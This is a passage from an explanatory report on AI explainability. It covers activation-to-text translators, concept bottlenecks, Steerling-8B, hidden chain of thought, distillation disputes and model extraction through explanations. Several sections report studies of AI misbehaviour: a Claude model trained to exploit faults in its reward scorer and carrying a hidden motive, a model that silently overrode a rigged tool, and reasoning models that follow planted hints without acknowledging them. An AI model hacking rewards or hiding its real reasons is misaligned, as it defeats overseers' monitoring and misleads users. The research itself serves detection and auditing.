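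These methods attract more research than the evidence of their usefulness would suggest. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 19% with the internal mechanisms of networks. Only 11% of all the papers included a study with users.

### Translating activity into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces sentences instead of graphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two modified copies of the model being studied. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only that description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

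Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training relies on the round trip. If *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, the aim is to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The researchers measure what share of the variation in the activations the reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

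This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer to imitate another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

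### How accurate is the translation?

One way to test a description is to edit it and see how the model's output changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

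Claims about the prompt are easier to check, because anyone can compare them with the text. Many were false. Given a passage on Korea's Joseon dynasty, the translator named a historical source that the passage did not contain. The translator was right about general themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the translations for themes and try to confirm what they find with other methods.

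The reconstructor is of limited help in spotting false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this is a problem in principle, because a good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it is true. Suppose the translator mentions the same king in every description of a passage about the Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that the king's name means "Joseon" and rebuild the activation accurately, even if the passage never mentions him.

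Studies disagree on whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in their Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that longer training made the text more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single one. On three families of open models, this method produced equally useful text and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

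A claim can also be true of an activation without explaining the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which judges translations claim by claim, separates whether a claim is true from whether it explains the output. For example, a model may represent that a loan applicant is French without using that fact in its decision. To find out whether the model used it, someone has to change the activation or the application and see whether the decision changes.

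In the most practical test, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to find its hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known faults in the program that scores its answers during training, and this motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with translations and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. For example, they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive that linked this habit to the others.

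Translations raised the success rate at least fourfold, but the agent still failed in about six of every seven attempts. Translation also takes a lot of computation, because the translator writes about 500 tokens for every activation. In May, its developers considered it impractical to translate every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by splitting the networks into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on work that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

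One reason for the shift is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved in particular incidents. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

People who read only a model's text may therefore catch fewer problems, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly. One way to do this is to translate that activity into text. The published tests suggest that this should not be the main safeguard, because the translations were often broadly right but contained false details.

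Tools that need less computation are improving too. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a better version of the *Jacobian lens* in *Circuits Updates*. The lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The new version sorts activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They describe the work as preliminary.

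### A reason for one decision

With full access and enough time, a developer can sometimes find the reason for a particular output. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict and had not planned to deceive the user.

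The user who received that answer could not have investigated it, because both methods require access to the model's internals. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers software that anyone can use to produce attribution graphs for models whose weights are public. A bank using such a model could try to trace a refusal. But each graph explains only one token of the output, an expert has to interpret it, and the result may be no clearer than the graph for the multiple-choice question.

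These methods cannot yet dependably meet the legal standards for credit decisions. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and US lenders must give specific and accurate reasons. A translation that mixes true themes with invented details meets neither standard. The bank would do better to look for counterfactuals, which show what the decision depends on but not how the model reached it. If the bank must also explain how the model reached the decision, it would have to use a simpler model, or perhaps a language model trained from the start to be readable.

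Regulators have more use for the new tools, because they can investigate a pattern of failures instead of a single case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Translations contained references to Russian long before the model began its answer, and even before the user's text gave any obvious clue. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. A regulator could check such a finding by inspecting the data and require the developer to correct the data, even if the translations that prompted the search were partly wrong.

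## Language models built to be readable: what the white-box version costs

A bank that wanted to explain decisions based on text could look for a language model designed to be readable. A points score or a rule list won't work on raw text, because single words, like single pixels in an X-ray, mean too little by themselves. The word "debt" may appear in a letter because the writer owes money or because they have just paid everything off. A network first has to turn the text or image into meaningful features, and developers have tried to make at least part of that network readable.

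### Named concepts in the middle of the network

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer in which the network scores concepts that people have named. A simple function of those scores alone then produces the output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the input *x* into concept scores and *f* turns the scores into a prediction. The idea dates back to at least 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems. Researchers revived it with deep networks from about 2018, for example to diagnose eye disease. Koh and colleagues then showed how to turn any ordinary network into such a model, given labelled concepts.

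Suppose a bank uses such a model to read applicants' letters and approves anyone who reaches 20 points. The concepts and weights are invented.

| Concept | Score from 0 to 1 | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 0.9 | 40 | 36 |
| Past trouble with debt | 0.7 | −50 | −35 |
| Clear purpose for the loan | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | | | 11 |

The bank refuses the loan, mainly because of the debt. If a loan officer reads the letter and finds that the debts belonged to the applicant's brother, they can set the debt score to 0. The total rises to 46 and the model approves the loan. The officer still can't see why the network scored the debt at 0.7, because *g* is an ordinary deep network, but they can check the score against the letter.

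Koh and colleagues tested the method on two image tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists already look for, such as bone spurs. The bottleneck model's typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. The second was telling 200 bird species apart, using 112 attributes, such as wing colour, as the concepts. The best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%.

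### Leakage and labels

The two halves of that bird model were trained together, which allows the network to adjust its concept scores to suit the final prediction. The scores can then carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called *leakage*. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that leakage undermines both the meaning of the concepts and the effect of correcting them.

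Suppose two applicants to the bank have equally steady jobs, but only the first lives in a rich district. The network has learned to score the job at 0.9 for people from rich districts and 0.8 for everyone else. If both applicants score 0.5 on the other two concepts, their totals are 21 and 17. The bank approves the first and refuses the second because of where they live, but the explanation mentions only their jobs. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this difference, but it would also remove any legitimate information about how clearly a letter supports a concept.

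When Koh and colleagues trained the two halves of the bird model separately, so that *f* learned only from the true concept labels, the error rose to 24.0%. Some of the accuracy that joint training recovered may therefore have come from leakage, though the network may also have learned better versions of the concepts.

The labels are expensive too. Radiologists had graded the ten concepts in the knee X-rays. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows were labelled as having black wings, all of them were. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, name the expert knowledge and labour required as an obstacle to wider adoption. Developers now often use another AI model to do the labelling, which makes the concepts only as reliable as that model.

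### Bottlenecks for text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, automated concept labelling for text. They used ChatGPT to generate concepts for each possible answer, such as "overpriced" for "negative review". A program then scored how closely each training text matched each concept. Each task had between 208 and 476 concepts.

| Task | Ordinary model | Bottleneck, raw labels | Bottleneck, corrected labels |
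|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

With corrected concept labels, the readable model was about as accurate as the ordinary one and took about as long to train. But the correction used each review's correct sentiment label. If a review was positive, every concept belonging to negative reviews was set to zero, even if the reviewer had complained about the price. "Overpriced" then means something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall", which looks a lot like leakage.

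When the researchers removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model found a complaint about price in 79% of these reviews. In the rest, either the checking model missed the complaint or the concept had represented something other than price. Human raters mostly agreed that the concepts fitted the texts that activated them most, giving an average rating of 4.12 out of 5.

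Writing text is harder than classifying it, because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might need. Sun and colleagues therefore started from Llama 3 8B, a model with public weights, and placed unnamed neurons beside the named ones. They trained the unnamed neurons to make it hard for a program to detect the named concepts in them. When they increased the activation of the neuron for one of the four news concepts, such as "sport", the model wrote about that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training.

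The readable model produced somewhat worse text than the ordinary model on three of the four datasets, as measured by *perplexity*. This is a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, so lower is better. The readable model's Yelp reviews scored 13.0, against 6.6 for the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because garbled text scores around 500. A bigger limitation is that a reader of the news model learns only which of four topics it is writing about. Most of what determines the next word has to pass through the unnamed neurons.

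### Networks with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable instead of adding a named layer. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

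Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. Gao and colleagues worked out how one model chooses it:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
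3. That value makes the model produce the matching mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze every other node at its average activity, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit's nodes.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model decides whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause errors, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

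Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with equal overall performance. The researchers fully worked through only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The parts of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them, so the circuit does not explain everything those parts do.

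Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in training and in use, than ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and they doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary models. This strengthens the evidence that sparse models are readable but does not reduce the computation they need.

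### Steerling-8B and its remainder

The most ambitious attempt is an eight-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) advertises it as the first model that can trace any token to its context, to human concepts and to its training data. In June the company began offering it by invitation on a platform called Clarity, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents as an alternative to black-box systems.

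Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describe how it works. Just before the output, a *concept module* splits the model's activation *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

Here *k* is a weighted sum of patterns for named concepts, from a library of 33,732. The second part, *u*, is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names, and ε is the remainder. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of every possible next token splits into the same three parts.

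The parts always add up exactly to the score, but only because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Suppose the token "refused" has a score of 5.0, made up of 1.5 from named concepts, 2.9 from unnamed ones and 0.6 from the remainder. If the module had assigned 2.5 to the named concepts instead, the remainder would have been −0.4 and the score would still have been 5.0. Steerling-8B is therefore not a strict bottleneck, because part of the score can bypass the concepts.

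The developers randomly switched off the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. They also tried removing it altogether from a smaller model. That model's accuracy at choosing plausible endings for short passages fell from about 36% to 31%, on a test where random guessing gets 25%, so they kept the remainder.

In the final version of Steerling-8B, the concepts account for 89% of the size of the contributions to an output. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person can read. The module makes up only 4% of the model. The rest is an ordinary opaque network, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

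### Do the names mean what they seem to?

Guide Labs had language models write nearly 14 million tags for passages of text, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained another model to label the roughly 11 billion passages in the training data. To check the result, nine people looked at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of their answers they recognised a concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names slightly above human-written ones.

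Automatic naming therefore seems good enough to replace much of the human labour, but a sensible name can still leave something out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The label would mislead readers, although the concept's numerical contribution would be correct.

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concept scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the named scores feed directly into the output. A weaker version is harder to dismiss, which is that the opaque part of the network may give a word a high score for reasons unrelated to the concepts, and the module may then divide that score among concepts that only sound relevant.

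Guide Labs tested whether adding a concept's pattern to the model's activity would make the concept appear in its writing. Another language model judged the results for 72 concepts on a scale from 0 to 2, which combined the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. After the main training run, this method scored 1.02, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly their patterns were added. The named layer alone therefore did not give users reliable control. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to the added patterns, and the score rose to 1.15.

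### What Steerling-8B gave up

The main training run used 320 A100 chips for about 21 days. The compute figures in the table below come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which summarizes the technical report. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute | Basic version | Instruction version |
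|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs says its basic model scores within about 10% of its peers' average, which is roughly right. The instruction version, which is behind Clarity, scores about 26% below the average of the five models it is compared with. LLaDA is the most similar of the other models, because it also learns by filling in masked words and Guide Labs adapted LLaDA's recipe for instruction training. LLaDA scores far higher with only twice the compute.

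Some of this gap may have causes other than readability. The other models used about twice the compute or more, and the text for Steerling-8B's main training run contained little mathematics and code. Madsen and colleagues also found that they had masked too many words late in that run, which hurt the model's general knowledge. A later training stage restored that knowledge and improved results on every benchmark they tracked, but the model remained weak at writing code.

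A fairer test is to train the same network with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this with smaller models and concluded that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. This matched comparison covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude they describe for their evidence. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary models, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for the readable ones, a factor of about 31.

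Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest training run in that comparison, and its developers compared it with other companies' models, not with a matching ordinary model. They predicted its error fairly well from the smaller readable models. This shows that readable models improve predictably with more compute, but their gap to ordinary models could still change.

### Will the gap close?

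Guide Labs treats the remaining gap as an engineering problem. Gao and colleagues provide some support for this view, having found that a larger sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and more readable. New designs also keep appearing. PRISM, from 2026, builds each prediction from a few prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples, though at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B.

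The opposing view is that useful computation on open-ended tasks can't be described briefly enough for people to read. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, writing that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The results so far are consistent with the difficulty depending on the task. Where experts already judge by a list of signs, as with arthritis, a model can use a bottleneck without performing worse, but both the Sun and the Guide Labs models needed unnamed parts for open-ended writing. This gives a bank a reason to build a narrow model for scoring letters instead of waiting for a readable chatbot, though two designs are too few to show that models for open-ended writing will always need unnamed parts.

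The most useful next experiment would be to train an ordinary twin of Steerling-8B. The engineering view would be much stronger if the gap between the twins stayed small at that size and larger ones, and if developers could remove the remainder and most of the unnamed concepts without widening the gap. Outsiders would also need to show that they can predict, from a concept's name alone, what happens when they change its score.

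The opposing view would be stronger if enlarging the library eventually stopped raising the share of each prediction that passes through named concepts. Sparse models offer another test, because researchers can count the connections in a circuit. If the smallest working circuits kept growing with task difficulty until they were nearly as large as the model, a complete explanation would be too long for anyone to read.

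## Hidden reasoning text: explanations that would help a competitor copy the model

Many language models already produce text that looks like an explanation. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps in ordinary language before it answers. People can read this *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, without a sparse autoencoder or concept module, but the company that runs the model can choose not to show it.

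### Why OpenAI hid the text

OpenAI made that choice for o1, released in September 2024. On a US mathematics exam for strong school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why the company hides o1's reasoning text from users. OpenAI wanted to search the text for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the company does not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, because a model trained that way might leave out the plan and still carry it out. Without that training, the text may contain things that OpenAI would not want users to read. The company also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". It acknowledged that hiding the text has disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by training o1 to repeat useful ideas from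 its reasoning in its answers and by showing users a model-written summary.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train models on its reasoning text. He was unhappy with the decision to hide it. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and let users read the model's reasoning.

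A summary is a weaker explanation than the full reasoning text. It can misrepresent that text, which can itself misrepresent what the model computed. A user who sees only the summary cannot check for either error.

### Training on another model's answers

In *distillation*, a company trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It sends the teacher many questions, collects the replies and trains the student to predict them token by token. If *x* is a question and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, training minimises

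−Σ*ₜ* log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24. If the reply is only "408", a student model trained on it has to find a method by itself. If the reply also includes the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the student can learn the method too. A user could check the answer with the same steps, so the text that is most useful as an explanation also helps a competitor copy the model.

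In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, saying they had extracted Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, according to Just Security. Moonshot concentrated on tool use and reasoning for AI agents. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude partly to grade answers while training its own model. Hiding Claude's reasoning text would not have prevented this grading, because a grade is useful without the reasoning behind it.

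*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5. The accusation concerned Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had rejected similar rumours the day before. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that he credited K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. It also reports that Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI employee, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

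Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, answered Kratsios with a joke. He said Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and suggested that building a leading model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, so the gap was just over five weeks. China also rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) reported that several researchers pointed to the lack of evidence.

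The accusations continued in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

The two sides may be arguing about different things. Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model, but a model with an original architecture could still have learned partly from Claude's replies. Inspecting K3's training data would help outsiders settle this, but AI companies usually keep their datasets secret.

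### One explanation, every weight

Explanations can also reveal much simpler models. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied how much faster someone can rebuild a secret model if its owner provides explanations along with predictions. Rebuilding a model like this is called *model extraction*.

The simplest case is a linear model, such as the bank's invented points score. With *d* features, it has the form

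*f*(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*𝒹*x*𝒹

It contains *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so a competitor who sees only scores needs *d* + 1 well-chosen queries. For the bank's two features, three are enough:

| Invented applicant | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No income, no unpaid bills | 40 | Everyone starts with 40 points |
| €1,000 of income, no unpaid bills | 42 | Each €1,000 adds 2 points |
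| No income, one unpaid bill | 25 | Each unpaid bill costs 15 points |

If the bank explains each score with its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, every applicant will see 2 for income and −15 for bills. One explanation therefore reveals both weights, and the score that comes with it reveals the starting value. With 20 features, a competitor would still need only one query, compared with 21 without gradients.

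Shapley values reveal almost as much about the model. In the bank's example, the refused applicant lost 20 points for earning €10,000 less than average and 30 for having two more unpaid bills than average. Anyone who knows those averages can divide to find that the model adds 2 points per €1,000 of income and deducts 15 per unpaid bill.

A neural network has no single set of rates, because its gradient changes from one region of inputs to another. Milli and colleagues proved that gradients still make a network with one layer of *h* hidden units much easier to copy. With high probability, their method recovers a network that behaves identically, and the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to *h* log *h*, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

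Counting the unknowns shows roughly why. A network with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden units has 50,050 weights. A score is one number, so a competitor would need about 50,050 scores to determine all the weights. A gradient and a score together supply 1,001 numbers, so about 50 such pairs could contain enough information. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

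Milli and colleagues also tested a more general method on deeper image-classification networks, where the theorem does not apply. With 10 gradient queries, they copied a small network that reads handwritten digits, and the copy was 95% accurate. They needed 1,000 queries to reach that accuracy from predicted labels alone.

### How much ordinary explanations leak

Few companies would send customers a raw gradient. In *SoK* (September 2026), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction. They concluded that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting and that no defence works in every setting.

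Counterfactuals often helped to copy a model because they lie close to the boundary between acceptance and refusal. In one study, a copy built from 1,000 queries with counterfactuals matched about 93% of the original model's decisions on an income dataset. In another, LIME and SHAP helped to copy several simple models but did not help with images explained pixel by pixel. Slightly altering explanations before release was a weak defence, changing the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points in one test.

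The studies do not always show that explanations helped attackers copy the model. A fair test compares the same attacker with and without explanations, but many studies improved the attack in other ways at the same time. Attackers can also sometimes calculate their own explanations from the model's predictions, so a company that stops explaining its decisions will not necessarily keep its model secret. Most of the evidence concerns tables and images. Oksuz and colleagues found much less on language models, so their review only indirectly supports hiding reasoning text.

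They also describe a risk to the people who receive explanations. If someone finds the bank's letter saying that an applicant lost 20 points because of income, and knows the average income and the points per €1,000, they can work out that the applicant earns €30,000. An explanation can therefore be personal data that the bank has to protect, even if the bank is willing to reveal the model.

### Would the hidden text explain the answer?

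Users lose little when reasoning text is hidden if the text does not show why the model gave its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Models rewarded during training for exploiting such hints used them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

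Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that Young could assess. On average, they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5%, and a hint from a stolen answer key most often, at 79.4%.

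The percentages depend heavily on the method. R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may all have contributed. A second way of judging the same cases gave an average of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

Young also searched for words related to the hints, separately in the reasoning text and in the final answer. This is a cruder test, but the gap is large:

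| Model | Hint mentioned in reasoning text | Hint mentioned in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

A person who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint. OpenAI said it trained o1 to include useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers, but an idea that helps solve the problem is not the same as the reason the model chose an answer. The reasoning text is therefore an unreliable explanation, but it can still contain important information missing from the answer.

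Planted hints make it easy to know what influenced the model, but they test only one kind of omission. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work that found contradictions without planting anything. A model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and justify each answer separately. The paper also reports cases in which the reasoning text contained nothing false but left out an important part of the decision.

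Reasoning text may be more faithful when the task is hard. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a standard language model can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Adopting a professor's supposed answer takes very few steps, so the model doesn't need to write it down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but it also cites work showing that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

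Reasoning text may not tell loan applicants why they were refused. Refusing a loan because of one line in a file is more like following a hint than proving a theorem, so the model may not need to write down its real reason. The case for relying on written reasoning may also weaken over time, since Anthropic's interpretability team reported in December that newer models can solve more problems without it.

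As OpenAI argues, showing users the full text would give the company a strong incentive to train away anything embarrassing, which might make the text less faithful. That is a reason to keep the text out of training, but it does not justify hiding it from an auditor, who could read it without creating the same pressure.

### Faithful Defense: adding true conditions

For simpler models, researchers have looked for explanations that are true but of little use to a competitor. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes one such method, called Faithful Defense. Rudin objects to black-box models, but the three researchers accept that many companies will not use a readable model if explanations make it easy to copy.

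The method works on models made of rules, each of which leads to a refusal if an applicant meets all its conditions. Suppose one rule refuses anyone with an income below €5,000. The company can add other conditions that are true of the applicant, so that the explanation applies to fewer people. The numbers here are invented:

| Explanation | Past applicants who fit it |
|---|---|
| Income below €5,000 | 100 |
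| Income below €5,000 and savings below €5,000 | 70 |
| Income below €5,000 and aged 20 or under | 15 |

From the first explanation, a competitor learns that the model refuses all 100 people. From the third, they learn about only 15. If *r* is the set of conditions in the rule and *a* the set of added ones, the method chooses *a* to

minimise supp(*r* ∪ *a*), with |*a*| ≤ *l*

where supp counts the past applicants who meet every condition and *l* limits how many the company may add. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the company repeats it and reveals nothing new.

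Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, allowing a simulated attacker 2,000 queries. Faithful Defense consistently revealed less than showing the original rule did, and sometimes the attacker learned hardly more than from decisions without explanations. The attacker's copies of the model were clearly worse on two datasets and less obviously so on the third. A fast version of the method usually took under 0.1 seconds per explanation.

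The weakness is in the researchers' definition of a faithful explanation, which allows extra conditions as long as the explanation includes every condition of a rule that the applicant met. They point out that the company could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and another for older people without changing any decision, and that the longer explanation would then match a rule exactly.

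But a 20-year-old who receives this explanation could reasonably think they should reapply at 21, when they would be refused again because age made no difference. If the model never uses age, the explanation would also be hard to reconcile with US lending rules, which require the reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored. Faithful Defense protects the company partly by hiding which condition mattered, which is what the applicant most needs to know.

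### ExpProof: checking without seeing

A company could instead keep its model secret and prove that it calculated the explanation properly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME using two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* is a published string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it.

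The procedure for a bank would be as follows:

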